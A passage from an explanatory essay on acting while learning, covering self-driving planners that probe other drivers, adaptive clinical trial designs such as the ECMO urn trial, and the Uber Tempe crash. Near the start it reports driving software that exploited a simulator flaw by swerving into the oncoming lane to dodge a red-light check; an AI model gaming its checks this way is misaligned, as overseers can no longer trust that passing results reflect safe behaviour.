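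Sisask and colleagues also tested their software in CARLA, a different simulator from the one it had trained in. On one set of routes it scored about 30 out of 100, while Gigaflow's policy had scored 93. Part of the difference arose because their networks were a tenth of the size and had trained on different maps, but some failures came directly from mismatches between the simulators. In about 84% of the 110 red-light violations they inspected, the car had already crossed the stop line when the light turned red. CARLA counts that as a violation if the car has not fully entered the junction, but the training simulator did not. In the other 16%, the software had learned to exploit a flaw in the training simulator. The stop line covered only the lane entering the junction, so the car swung into the oncoming lane and drove around it.

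Early versions made no real progress in CARLA because they steered too much or too little. Sisask and colleagues fixed this by training on vehicles that responded up to 10% more or less strongly to the controls, without giving the software any information about which kind it was driving. They also varied tyre grip, using friction coefficients between 0.7 and 1.3. Varying the physics like this helps a policy cope with a real car, as long as the car's behaviour falls within the range used in training. Ice has a friction coefficient of around 0.1, so training would not have prepared the car for it.

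This experiment measured the gap between two simulators, so it can't show how large the gap would be on a street in Tartu, where the car wouldn't be given perfect information about every object. Sisask and colleagues consider their software's collision rate too high for real roads.

### Planning with beliefs about hidden facts

Even well-trained software can't see whether the driver in the next lane is paying attention. The standard model for such problems is the partially observable Markov decision process, in which some of the facts that matter are hidden. The car plans with both the situation x that it can see and its belief b, the probabilities it gives to the hidden facts. The best plan satisfies

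V(x, b) = minᵤ { cost(x, u) + E[V(x′, b′)] }

where V is the lowest expected cost from now on, u is an action, and x′ and b′ are the situation and belief that follow it.

The action u affects b′ as well as x′. If the car moves to a place with a better view, it will have more information at the next step and can choose better from then on. The engineer A. A. Feldbaum published a theory of this in 1960 and called it dual control, because the same action both steers the system and reveals something about it. Hu and Fisac (2022), in *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Human-Robot Interaction*, point out that the optimal plan probes only as far as probing improves the expected result. A planner that ignores the effect on b′ still learns from what it happens to see, but it never acts to see more.

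Moving sideways to see around an obstruction is the most harmless kind of probing. Suppose a car is passing a parked van, and a pedestrian is standing 2 m beyond the van's front end and half a metre in from its side. If the car's sensor passes 1 m from the side of the van, it first detects her when she is 6 m ahead. If it passes 2 m away, it detects her at 10 m. Moving over also leaves more room between the car and anyone who steps out, so with no oncoming traffic, the same movement makes the car safer and improves its view without requiring anyone else to react.

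### Nudging a driver to see how she reacts

Learning about a driver is harder because her attention may show only when she has something to react to. Suppose a car is about to move in front of a driver and estimates a 60% chance that she is attentive. While the car stays in its lane, attentive and distracted drivers both hold their speed, so the car learns nothing by watching. Suppose also that when the car edges towards her lane, an attentive driver slows down 80% of the time and a distracted one slows down by coincidence 10% of the time. The probability that she is attentive then rises to 92% if she slows down and falls to 25% if she doesn't.

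Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions Over Human Internal State*, had a car plan its own information-gathering actions, such as nudging into a human driver's lane to test her driving style. In simulation and in a user study, they found that the car estimated people's internal state significantly better when it probed them than when it only watched. The result concerns how much the car learned, so it doesn't establish that the nudges were safe.

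Hu and Fisac describe how a later planner from Sadigh's team makes the car probe. It adds a reward for learning to the car's ordinary objective, which Hu and Fisac write as

λ × (H(b) − H(b′))

where H is entropy, a measure of how uncertain a belief is, and λ sets how much learning is worth. The designers have to choose λ. If they set it too high, the car will nudge drivers even when their reactions couldn't change what it does next.

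Nudging into a driver's lane to test her reaction can endanger her. The risk is greatest if she is distracted, because she won't make room and the car hasn't yet detected that. The car must therefore be able to return to its own lane before she catches up. Suppose it needs 1.5 seconds to assess her reaction and 2 seconds to return. If she is 20 m behind and closing at 4 m/s, she catches up in 5 seconds, which leaves 1.5 seconds to spare. If she is only 10 m behind, she reaches the car one second before it is out of her way. An attentive driver may instead brake and be hit from behind.

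One nudge may also be too few to tell whether a driver is paying attention. In the example, there is still a 1 in 13 chance that she is distracted after she eases off. That is far too high for pulling in front of her if the manoeuvre depends on her making room. If she reacts to a second nudge, and the two reactions are independent, the chance drops to about 1 in 97, but the second nudge exposes her to the same danger again.

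### Letting the plan decide when to probe

Hu and Fisac's planner has no separate reward for learning. It samples a few possibilities for what the other driver is like, plans a branch of the future for each, and updates its belief about the driver along every branch. It stops modelling further learning after a few steps to keep the calculation manageable. The planner favours a nudge only if the information it reveals leads to better driving later in the plan. Hu and Fisac call this implicit dual control, and they call the method with a reward for learning explicit.

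Hu and Fisac's main test was a simulated overtaking manoeuvre. The other driver was distracted to an unknown degree and preferred either the left or the right lane. They ran each planner 100 times at each of several settings, from cautious to bold. The implicit planner's collision rate stayed below 15% even at its boldest setting, and it combined safety with efficient driving better than the planners that did not probe. The explicit planner also kept collisions low but drove less efficiently. In one run, a planner that did not probe spent the whole ten seconds behind a driver who would have made room for it, while the implicit planner overtook the same driver in six seconds.

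Collision rates of several per cent per encounter would be intolerable on a road. The test put the cars into close conflict every time, so its figures are useful for comparing planners but not for estimating crashes per kilometre. Hu and Fisac also used a soft safety limit, which the planner could break by accepting a penalty, so the limit did not guarantee that the car would avoid a collision.

### Limiting the worst cases

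Because average harm can be low even when a rare disaster is possible, engineers also limit tail risk, the risk in the worst few outcomes. A common measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR), which at the 5% level is the average of the worst 5% of outcomes.

Suppose a car can merge in two ways, each with 100 equally likely outcomes and an average clearance of 3 m from the other car. For a gradual merge, the five smallest clearances are 1.2, 1.1, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8 m, and their average, the CVaR, is 1.0 m. For a sharp merge, they are 1.2, 1.1, 0.6, −0.4 and −1.0 m, where a negative number means a collision, and the CVaR is 0.3 m. A rule requiring a CVaR of at least 0.5 m allows the gradual merge and forbids the sharp one. A rule requiring only a CVaR above zero would allow both, even though the sharp merge ends in a collision in two of its 100 outcomes.

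Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu (2026), in *When to Probe and When to Act*, make the required margin depend on how much the car knows about the other driver. Their planner requires

CVaR ≥ h + κ × (variance of the belief about the driver)

where h is the basic margin and κ sets how much extra is needed under uncertainty. They assume that clearances follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, so the CVaR at the 5% level is about μ − 2.06σ.

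Suppose, with invented figures, that h is 0.5 m, κ is 0.5, and the car's belief starts with a variance of 2. Any maneuver must then have a CVaR of at least 1.5 m. A merge with a mean clearance of 3 m and a standard deviation of 1 m has a CVaR of 0.94 m, so the car may not attempt it. If a cautious probe reduces the variance to 0.2, the required CVaR falls to 0.6 m, and the car may attempt the same merge. The planner also has less incentive to learn as the belief gets sharper, so it gradually stops probing without a separate rule for when to stop.

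Wang and colleagues ran their planner and four others 500 times each in two simulated situations, merging and crossing a junction without traffic lights. Their planner had six collisions while merging and seven at the junction. Hu and Fisac's planner had eight in each, and the later planner from Sadigh's team had 15 and 16. The difference between the first two planners is small enough to be due to chance. Wang and colleagues also adapted the other planners themselves, which may have put those planners at a disadvantage.

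In another experiment, they removed parts of their own planner to find out what each part did.

| Version of the planner | Collisions | Manoeuvres completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats its best guess as certain | 5.6% | 78.4% | 5.0 s |
| Probes, but has no adaptive limit | 2.1% | 88.2% | 6.2 s |
| Fixed tail-risk limit | 0.5% | 86.7% | 7.9 s |
| Probes, and relaxes the limit as it learns | 0.9% | 92.9% | 5.6 s |

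The full planner was much safer than the one that ignored uncertainty, but the version with a fixed limit had the fewest collisions. Per 1,000 attempts, the full planner completed 62 more manoeuvres than the fixed-limit version and had four more collisions. Wang and colleagues call this a favourable balance of safety and efficiency. After a failed merge, a car often only has to wait for the next gap, so the fixed limit may well be the better choice on a real road.

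### Staying safe whatever the driver does

Probing is less important if a car can stay safe without knowing what kind of driver it has met. *DualShield* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) calculates in advance the situations in which the car could no longer avoid a collision if the other driver made the worst possible move. The planner avoids these situations when it chooses a route, and a separate safety filter then changes any command that would bring the car too close to one. The "dual" in the name refers to these two uses of the calculation, not to Feldbaum's dual control.

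The test was a simulated U-turn in front of two other vehicles. Each might make room for the car, ignore it or accelerate as hard as possible to block it. DualShield completed all 100 trials without a collision, although it predicted that both vehicles would keep a constant speed. A similar planner that only penalised getting too close had collisions in 10% of trials. A more traditional planner had no collisions but never completed the turn.

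A hundred trials without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 3%. The protection also covers only the moves the designers thought possible. In the quarter-scale test, the other vehicles could accelerate or brake by at most 1 m/s² and turn by at most 10 degrees per second. A real driver can brake and swerve harder than that, even allowing for the scale. If the designers widen these limits to include everything a driver might do, the car has to treat more situations as dangerous and may wait like the traditional planner.

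All three planners were also too slow for a real car in these tests. DualShield took 0.78 seconds to plan each 0.1-second step. Wang and colleagues' planner took 0.32 seconds when merging and 0.65 seconds at the junction, for steps of the same length. Hu and Fisac's took about half a second to plan a 0.2-second step with one other person in the scene, and four seconds with three, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 56 m.

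### What simulated people leave out

Hu and Fisac used the same game-theoretic method to generate their simulated drivers and to predict their behavior. The planner had to work out which kind of driver it had met, but it already had a model of every kind. A real driver may do something the model doesn't include, such as slowing down to look for a house number, and the car could mistake this for an invitation to merge.

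Probing can also change the other driver. A nudge may startle a distracted driver into paying attention or provoke a patient one into closing the gap. Wang and colleagues assume that a driver's character stays the same throughout the encounter, and Hu and Fisac leave the car's effect on a driver's hidden state to future work.

*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) reports that software trained by self-play, practising only with copies of itself, often adapts too closely to its own habits. *SPACeR* (2025) describes the difference from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using such software on real roads. Sisask and colleagues found an example in 63 scenes where one vehicle approached on a main road and another from a side road with a stop line. The vehicles never collided, but the one on the main road gave way in 59% of the scenes. When the researchers hid the stop lines from the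 software, the outcome changed in only one scene. Two copies of the same software can settle who goes first without traffic rules, but a person on the main road expects the other car to wait.

Adding recordings of human driving to simulated training can reduce collisions. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), software trained on 100 maps without human data had collisions in 34.6% of test scenes. Adding 30 minutes of human driving reduced this to 22.4%, while adding three hours reduced it only to 25.5%. Using more maps had a larger effect. Software trained on 50,000 maps without human data had collisions in 7.6% of scenes. But the other vehicles in these tests followed simple programmed rules, so the figures don't show how the software would perform around human drivers.

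People also adapt to the cars they meet. If pedestrians learn that robotaxis always stop, some may step out in front of them more readily. Drivers who learn that a nudge is only a test may stop making room. Recordings made before such cars were common can't contain these reactions, so developers can discover them only in real traffic.

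## Clinical trials: balancing patients in the trial against future patients

No simulator can yet replace testing a drug on people. In a randomised trial, doctors assign patients to treatments at random, usually with equal odds. They don't know beforehand which group will get the worse treatment, but they know that one probably will.

Letting doctors choose who gets which treatment can make the better treatment look worse. Suppose a new treatment cures 80% of mild cases and 40% of severe ones, while the old treatment cures 70% and 30%. Doctors give the new treatment mainly to the sickest patients, so 80 severe and 20 mild cases get it, while 20 severe and 80 mild cases get the old one. The new treatment then cures 48 patients in 100 and the old one cures 62, although the new one works better for both mild and severe cases. Randomisation prevents how ill a patient is from affecting which treatment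 she gets. It also balances, on average, differences between patients that nobody has measured.

The usual ethical justification is equipoise, which means genuine uncertainty among experts about which treatment is better. The philosopher Benjamin Freedman argued in 1987 that the test should be "honest, professional disagreement among expert clinicians", as quoted in *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* (Robertson, Lee and colleagues, 2023), a review of the methods discussed below. He rejected an individual doctor's uncertainty as the test because most doctors lean one way and a few good results can tip them further. *Adaptive trials, efficiency, and ethics* (Hey, 2019) draws two requirements from equipoise. Every patient must get at least competent care, and taking part must not put patients at a systematic disadvantage.

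### Deciding when to stop

Results that come in during a trial can end the equipoise that justified it. Large trials therefore usually have an independent monitoring committee, which sees the results for each treatment while the doctors in the trial do not. The committee can recommend stopping if one treatment is clearly better or does unexpected harm.

Checking a trial's results repeatedly raises the risk of finding a difference that is due to chance. If a committee tests the results at five equally spaced points and uses the usual 5% threshold each time, two equally good treatments will appear to differ in about 14% of trials. One standard stopping rule compensates by using a threshold of about 1.6% at each of the five points. *Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs* (Burnett, Mozgunov and colleagues, 2020) reports that trials with planned early stopping need fewer patients on average,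 though a trial that runs to its maximum size needs slightly more than one without planned early stopping.

Until the evidence reaches the threshold, the trial keeps assigning patients to both groups with the same odds, even if one treatment is ahead. The statistician Donald Berry objects to this in *Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials* (Berry, 2025). He calls it unethical for investigators to blind themselves to results on the grounds that those results might have ethical implications. A monitoring committee partly answers this objection by reviewing the results during the trial, but it normally leaves the odds unchanged until it stops the trial.

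### Thompson's rule

In 1933 William Thompson proposed changing the odds of receiving each treatment during a trial as results come in. Under his rule, the chance that the next patient gets a treatment equals the current probability that it is the best one. This approach is called response-adaptive randomisation, and Thompson's rule was its earliest form.

Suppose a doctor has given each of two treatments to four patients. The first cured three of them and the second cured one. If she began by regarding every cure rate p as equally likely, her probabilities now follow the curves

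20p³(1 − p) for the first treatment and 20p(1 − p)³ for the second.

The probability that the first treatment has the higher cure rate is then 113/126, or about 90%, so the next patient has about a 90% chance of getting it. Instead of calculating this probability, a computer can apply the rule by drawing one cure rate at random from each curve and picking the treatment with the higher draw.

The odds have moved from 50:50 to 90:10 after only eight patients, a large shift based on weak evidence. If both treatments cured half of all patients, two groups of four would still differ by two or more cures 29% of the time. Further results can correct an early mistake, but they come in slowly for a treatment that only one patient in ten receives.

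Statisticians have therefore softened the rule. One version, by Thall and Wathen, takes the square root of the odds, so 90:10 becomes about 75:25. Another lets the odds move further from 50:50 as the trial goes on. In a trial of 200 patients, it would give the ninth patient only a 51% chance of getting the treatment that was ahead.

Robertson and colleagues note that the regret of Thompson's rule meets the theoretical lower limit for very large numbers of patients. But the rule uses only past results and doesn't account for how many patients are still to come.

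### The Gittins index

A doctor who wanted the most cures could in principle plan the trial backwards. She would work out the best choice for the last patient after every possible sequence of earlier treatments and results, then do the same for the patient before, and so on. This becomes very hard to compute when there are several treatments. In the 1970s, John Gittins and David Jones found a much simpler solution for a trial that never ends and gives slightly less weight to each later patient. Each treatment gets a number, now called the Gittins index, that depends only on its own results. The best policy is always to use the treatment with the highest index.

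For results such as blood pressure that follow a bell curve with a known spread, Smith and Villar (2017), in *Bayesian adaptive bandit-based designs using the Gittins index for multi-armed trials*, give the index as

average result so far + σ × ν(n, d)

where σ is the spread of results between patients, n is the number of patients who have had the treatment, and d is the weight on the future. The second term is a bonus for what the doctor could still learn. It shrinks quickly as n grows and is larger when later patients count for more. Suppose, with invented figures, that one drug has lowered blood pressure by an average of 10 points in 50 patients and has a bonus of 0.5, while another has lowered it by 9 points in four patients and has a bonus of 3. The next patient gets the second drug, because its index is 12 and the other's is 10.5.

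Gittins and his colleagues called clinical trials the "chief practical motivation" for this work. But in 2021, Barnett, Villar and colleagues wrote in *A novel statistical test for treatment differences in clinical trials* that they still knew of no trial that had used such a model.

One reason is that the index doesn't assign treatments at random. A doctor who can predict the next treatment can influence which patient gets it, for example by holding back a very ill patient until the treatment she prefers comes up. The rule also requires each patient's result before the next patient starts. And because it soon gives nearly everyone the same treatment, the trial has low power, meaning a low chance of detecting a real difference between treatments.

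Researchers have tried to fix these faults. *A Bayesian adaptive design for clinical trials in rare diseases* (Williamson, Jacko and colleagues, 2016) works out the treatment plan backwards from the last patient, but always leaves some chance of either treatment and heavily penalises any plan that gives a treatment to fewer than a set number of patients. In simulations, this design put many more patients on the better treatment than equal odds did, and had much more power than the plan that only maximised cures. Barnett and colleagues kept the unequal groups but changed the final test to count how often the algorithm favoured the new treatment. In one example with 20 patients in ten batches, the algorithm would have to favour the new treatment in all ten for a positive result, which would happen 4.3% of the time if the treatments were equally good.

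### ECMO: twelve babies and one comparison

Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) uses a simplified heart-lung machine, which draws blood from a vein, adds oxygen and returns it to the body so that a newborn's failing lungs can rest. The treatment requires surgery and anti-clotting drugs, and doctors feared that it would cause bleeding in the brain.

By the early 1980s, a group led by Robert Bartlett at the University of Michigan had seen ECMO save 28 of 40 babies who weighed over 2 kg at birth and whom they had expected to die. The group wanted a randomised trial but were reluctant to withhold ECMO from half the babies. *Extracorporeal Circulation in Neonatal Respiratory Failure* (Bartlett, Roloff and colleagues, 1985) describes their compromise, a rule called randomised play-the-winner.

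The rule works like drawing balls from an urn. The urn starts with one ball for ECMO and one for conventional care (a ventilator and drugs). For each baby, the statisticians draw a ball, assign that treatment and put the ball back. They then add an ECMO ball if the baby survives on ECMO or dies on conventional care, and a conventional ball if the baby survives on conventional care or dies on ECMO. Randomisation stops when they have added ten balls of one kind.

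The first baby got ECMO and survived, which made the odds 2:1 in favour of ECMO. The second baby got conventional care and died, so the odds rose to 3:1. The next eight all got ECMO and survived, which brought the number of added balls to ten and ended the randomisation. Two more babies then got ECMO without a draw and survived. In total, all 11 babies on ECMO survived, and the one on conventional care died. Bartlett and colleagues describe all 11 as randomly chosen, but by their own stopping rule only nine were. One survivor had bleeding in the brain that left severe damage.

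Bartlett and colleagues concluded that the study "proves that ECMO improves survival". They also conceded that it would have been better to start with two or three pairs of balls. Every baby's result added an ECMO ball, whichever treatment the baby had received. Given those results, the original urn had a 36% chance of putting at most one of the first ten babies on conventional care, compared with 13% for an urn that started with three pairs.

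With only one baby on conventional care, the trial provided almost no comparison between the treatments. Suppose the treatments were equally good and one of the twelve babies was going to die on either. There would be a 1 in 12 chance that this was the baby on conventional care. If the investigators had put six babies on each treatment, and all six on conventional care had died while all six on ECMO survived, the corresponding chance would have been 1 in 924. But the investigators estimated that at least 80% of such babies died without ECMO, so putting five more on conventional care would have meant about four more deaths.

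Their argument therefore rested mostly on how earlier babies had fared, and they published no detailed records of them. Ware (1989), in *Investigating Therapies of Potentially Great Benefit*, adds two reasons for doubt. The baby on conventional care was the most severely ill of the twelve, and another hospital had reported that all 15 of its babies survived with gentler use of the ventilator.

### The trials that followed

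Ware and his colleagues at two Boston hospitals decided that the Michigan results did not justify routine use of ECMO. At their hospitals, 11 of 13 babies with the severe form of the disease had died in 1982 and 1983. They designed a trial that would assign babies to the two treatments with equal odds until four had died on one of them, and then give all later babies the other. They chose a limit of four because it gave a 77% chance of detecting the large difference they expected, compared with 55% for a limit of three.

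The fourth death came after 19 babies had entered the trial. Six of the ten on conventional care had survived, as had all nine on ECMO. The next 20 babies all got ECMO, and 19 survived.

Six of the ten babies on conventional care survived, although the hospitals' records suggested that only one or two would. Comparing ECMO with those records would have greatly overestimated its benefit. The comparison within the trial was also fragile, because if four of the first 19 babies were going to die whatever their treatment, there was a 5.4% chance that all four would be on conventional care. The later 20 babies strengthened the result, but they had no comparison group of their own and were older when they entered the trial.

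Macrae and Field (2016), in *Our study 20 years on*, recall that American hospitals adopted ECMO quickly, but that adoption was slower elsewhere because the two early American trials were of poor quality. British doctors also worried that more babies would survive only to live with severe disabilities. All five British ECMO centres agreed to offer the treatment to newborns only within a randomised trial, which they ran from 1993 to 1995.

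That trial, *UK collaborative randomised trial of neonatal extracorporeal membrane oxygenation* (1996), kept the odds of assignment to each treatment equal throughout. It enrolled 185 babies from 55 hospitals and stopped early when its monitoring committee saw a clear advantage for ECMO.

| Trial | How babies were allocated | Survived on conventional care | Survived on ECMO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 1985 | Urn that favoured the winner | 0 of 1 | 11 of 11 |
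| Boston, 1989 | Equal odds until four deaths, then ECMO only | 6 of 10 | 28 of 29 |
| United Kingdom, 1996 | Equal odds | 38 of 92 (41%) | 63 of 93 (68%) |

Survival on ECMO may have been lower in the British trial partly because of the trial's design. Roberts explains in *Economic evaluation and randomised controlled trial of extracorporeal membrane oxygenation* that the babies assigned to ECMO first had to travel to one of the five specialist centres. The benefit lasted, and Bennett, Johnson and colleagues (2001) reported improved survival and a favourable outcome at age four.

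If the 92 British babies on conventional care had survived at the same rate as those on ECMO, about 24 more would have lived. The Michigan rule may have saved around four more babies than equal groups would have, but it left so much doubt that other doctors had to repeat the comparison with many more babies.

Blaming the rule for all 24 deaths would be unfair. Twelve babies were too few to show whether ECMO caused disability, so British doctors might have wanted their own trial even if Michigan had used equal groups. Without the British trial, many of the babies in it might not have been offered ECMO. But the urn removed the comparison group, which is the one thing a randomised trial adds to a series of successful cases.

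### Berry's case for adapting

The Michigan trial discouraged response-adaptive randomisation for about twenty years. Berry, whose consulting firm designs adaptive trials, thinks this was a loss. In his view, treating patients well inside a trial matters as much as treating later patients well, and trials should aim to treat everyone with the disease effectively. On this view, generalisable knowledge is valuable because it helps patients, and poor treatment of people in the trial has to be weighed against it.

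On this view, the right design depends on the patient horizon, the number of present and future patients the results could help. Berry contrasts coronary artery disease, which kills about 380,000 Americans a year, with Tay-Sachs disease, a fatal inherited disorder that affects fewer than 50 American newborns a year. A large trial with equal odds may be reasonable for heart disease, since nearly everyone who benefits will be outside it, but a Tay-Sachs trial might include most patients with the disease. The value of the doctor's test that broke even at four patients also depended on how many patients the result could help.

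For Tay-Sachs, Berry would give each promising new treatment to every available patient until it was clear from the death rate that the treatment was no improvement. This approach relies on comparing patients with past records, which is risky for a disease like the one in Boston, where the records were badly misleading. The comparison is safer when the disease has nearly always taken the same course without treatment.

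Berry also calculates how many more patients an adaptive trial can cure. If each treatment's cure rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, assigning patients to two treatments with equal odds cures an average of 50 in 100. The best adaptive plan cures about 65, and a doctor who knew the better treatment from the start would cure about 67. The gain is this large partly because two cure rates picked that way differ by 33 percentage points on average, while most treatments that doctors compare are much closer together.

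### Which objections hold for which designs

Robertson and colleagues simulated trials with a more typical difference, in which the old treatment worked for 25% of patients and the new one for 35%. They ran 10,000 simulations of each design. The table includes a coin toss for each patient, Thompson's rule, a randomised version of the Gittins index, and a design that aims for a moderate ratio between the groups.

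| Method | Average successes in 200 patients | Chance that the worse treatment gets over 20 more patients than the better one | Average successes in 654 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 60 | 7% | 196 |
| Thompson's rule | 65 | 14% | 220 |
| Randomised Gittins index | 66 | 11% | 222 |
| Moderate target ratio | 61 | 0.3% | 199 |
| Better treatment for everyone | 70 | 0% | 229 |

Thompson's rule gained five extra successes in 200 patients, but it was twice as likely as a coin toss to put many more patients on the worse treatment. Critics have used results like this to argue against all response-adaptive randomisation. The table supports their objection to Thompson's rule in small trials of similar treatments, but not to designs with a moderate target. The risk also shrinks when one treatment is much better. In the 200-patient trials, once the new treatment's success rate exceeded about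 40%, a coin toss was more likely than any of the adaptive methods to put many more patients on the worse treatment.

Unequal groups can also reduce a trial's statistical power. Suppose both treatments cure about 30% of patients. With 100 patients in each group, the difference between the cure rates has a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of about 6.5 percentage points. With 180 in one group and 20 in the other, it is 10.8 points. To reach 6.5 points with the same 90:10 split, the trial would need about 556 patients, with only 56 in the smaller group, compared with 100 in the equal trial. That could be better for the patients taking part, but patients outside the trial would wait much longer for the result, and a rare disease may not have 556 patients.

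Equal groups don't always give the most power either. When treatments either work or fail, the most powerful split puts more patients on the treatment whose results vary more. If one treatment cures 60% of patients and the other 90%, that split gives 62% of patients the worse treatment. To minimize failures at a given power, designers can instead assign patients in proportion to the square roots of the cure rates, which here gives 55% of patients the better treatment. According to Robertson and colleagues, designs that aim for this split have about as much power as equal groups, or slightly more.

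But such designs help the patients in the trial very little. In the table, the design with a moderate target, which used this square-root rule, gained one extra success in 200 patients and three in 654. Thompson's rule and the Gittins index gained far more because they moved much further from equal groups, but this also exposes them to the objections. Robertson and colleagues are right that a fault in one design is not a reason to reject them all. Still, researchers who want a large benefit for the patients in their trial have to accept some of those faults.

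A trial can also mislead if its patients change over time. Suppose two treatments are equally good, and the patients who join later are less ill. In the first half of the trial, each treatment gets 50 patients, and 40% recover. Treatment A happens to look better for a while, so in the second half it gets 80 patients and treatment B gets 20, and now 60% recover on each. Overall, 68 of the 130 patients on A recover (52%), compared with 32 of the 70 on B (46%), only because a larger share of A's patients joined in the second half, when patients were less ill.

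Robertson and colleagues report simulations of this effect in trials of 100 patients with two equally good treatments. When the success rate rose by 24 percentage points during the trial, trials using the randomised Gittins index wrongly found a difference between the treatments almost 25% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. The error rate was almost 15% with a version of Thompson's rule and just above 5% with the square-root design. Statisticians can remove the false gap in the example by comparing only patients who joined at about the same time, but they lose some statistical power. Drift is most likely in very long trials and in epidemics, where both the disease and its treatment can change quickly.

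Some critics also object that unequal odds are incompatible with equipoise, since favouring one treatment seems to imply that it is better. Robertson and colleagues reply that experts can disagree without splitting 50:50. Hey argues that if every treatment in the trial still satisfies equipoise, patients gain nothing by being in one group rather than another, so nobody should tell them that changing odds work to their advantage. He thinks it makes more sense to drop a treatment altogether once it is known to be worse. His argument is persuasive when the early results are mostly noise, but less so when there is a 90% chance that one treatment is better, because a patient could sensibly prefer that treatment even while some experts remained unconvinced.

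### Current practice

Most trials still assign patients to treatments with fixed odds. According to Robertson and colleagues, the best-known recent exceptions, such as I-SPY 2 in breast cancer and REMAP-CAP in pneumonia and later COVID-19, change the odds as part of a larger design. In I-SPY 2, investigators could also add promising drugs and drop failing ones, which arguably mattered more than changing the odds. Changing the odds is useless if results arrive only after the last patient has joined, and it can be awkward to administer. In the United Kingdom, the companies that run randomisation systems commonly charge for every change to the odds and pause the trial while they make it.

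Regulators permit adaptive trials under certain conditions. In 2025 the International Council for Harmonisation, through which drug regulators agree on common standards, published E20, a draft guideline on adaptive designs for trials meant to confirm that a treatment works. Under the draft, sponsors should plan every adaptation in advance, limit the chance of a false conclusion, produce reliable estimates of the benefit, and keep interim results away from people who could influence the trial.

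The US Food and Drug Administration followed in January 2026 with draft guidance on Bayesian methods, which combine a trial's results with a stated starting belief, as Thompson's rule does. The draft allows sponsors to base a trial's main conclusion on such an analysis if they justify the starting belief and set the standard for success beforehand. Designers usually check an adaptive plan by simulating thousands of trials in which the treatments are equally good. If the final test finds too many false differences, they tighten it, but this check covers only the situations they thought to simulate.

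### TGN1412: six men before the first reaction was understood

Before doctors compare a new drug with an old one, they have to find a dose that people can tolerate. They usually do this by raising the dose in steps, as the engineers did with the car's speed on the wet bend. Burnett and colleagues describe a cancer trial that treated patients in groups of three, starting with one drug at 250 mg per square metre of body surface a day. At 500 mg, one patient had a serious side effect, so the doctors treated three more at that dose, and none of those three had one. At 750 mg, two patients had serious side effects, so the doctors went back to 500 mg.

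Newer methods use all the results so far to estimate the risk at each dose. One, escalation with overdose control, picks the highest dose for which there is less than, say, a 25% chance that more than a third of patients would suffer a serious side effect. Like the safe-set algorithms, these methods estimate the risk of an untried dose from results at nearby doses, so they can fail if the risk jumps from one dose to the next.

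In March 2006, doctors at a research unit in Northwick Park Hospital in London gave people the first doses of TGN1412, an antibody that stimulates the immune system. Six healthy men received it at intervals of about ten minutes, and two others received a placebo. The dose was 500 times smaller than one that monkeys had tolerated. Within about 90 minutes, all six men who received the drug had a violent immune reaction, and their organs then began to fail. All six survived after intensive care, some with lasting injuries.

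The tests in monkeys had been falsely reassuring because human immune cells reacted to the drug in a way that monkey cells did not. Nobody could be sure of that beforehand, but the investigators could still have limited the harm by waiting a day after the first man's dose. They would have learned enough from his reaction to protect the other five. Instead, they dosed the men at ten-minute intervals and learned of the danger too late.

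Later that year, an expert group appointed by the British government recommended that investigators give a new high-risk drug to one person at a time and observe each person before treating the next. It also recommended basing the first dose on the smallest amount likely to have any effect in humans, as well as on the amount that animals could tolerate. European regulators adopted similar rules in 2007 and tightened them in 2017, after a volunteer died in a drug trial in Rennes, France.

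### CAST: the harm that nobody was measuring

In the 1980s, doctors gave many heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats. Patients with many irregular beats were more likely to die suddenly, and the drugs reduced the number of these beats, so doctors assumed the drugs would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested that assumption. It included only patients whose irregular beats the drugs had already suppressed, and randomly assigned them to continue with a drug or switch to a placebo.

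The investigators stopped giving two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, in 1989. The drugs had suppressed irregular heartbeats but made patients more likely to die. After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking them had died, compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo, or about one extra death for every 22 patients treated.

A doctor who refused to enter her patients in CAST because she didn't want to risk giving them a placebo would have kept them on the more dangerous treatment. She could not easily have discovered the mistake in ordinary practice, because heart attack survivors often die suddenly without any drug, so each death looked like the result of the disease she was treating. Doctors had been exposing patients to the risk of an experiment without the comparison group needed to learn from it.

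## Crash investigations: what the cars knew and did

A self-driving car stores what its sensors detected, how its software interpreted the data and what the car then did. After a crash, investigators can use these records to work out where the software's interpretation was uncertain and how the car behaved during that time. Crashes are unplanned, whereas researchers decide before a clinical trial what they will compare and record.

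### Tempe: a pedestrian the software never recognised

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving software, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents without assigning blame, gives this sequence of events in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

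| Seconds before impact | What the software classified her as | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Moving along the next lane, or standing still |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
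| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; the car planned to steer round it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the software held back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | An alarm sounded and the software planned a gradual slowdown |

Each time the classification changed, the software treated Herzberg as a new object and discarded her earlier positions. It then had to predict her path from what objects of that class usually do. A vehicle or bicycle in the next lane normally continues along it, so when the software classified her as one, it predicted that she would too. It treated unknown objects as stationary.

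Her earlier positions would have been enough to predict the collision. She was about 10 feet from the central reservation when the radar first detected her, and 1.7 seconds later she entered the lane next to the car's. Judging by the lane widths, she was walking at nearly 6 feet a second. At that pace she would be in the car's lane when the car arrived 3.9 seconds later.

The software also didn't need to identify her correctly, because the car should have slowed down for any vehicle, bicycle or person moving towards its lane. Yet each time the software changed its classification of her, it erased the evidence of movement needed for that decision.

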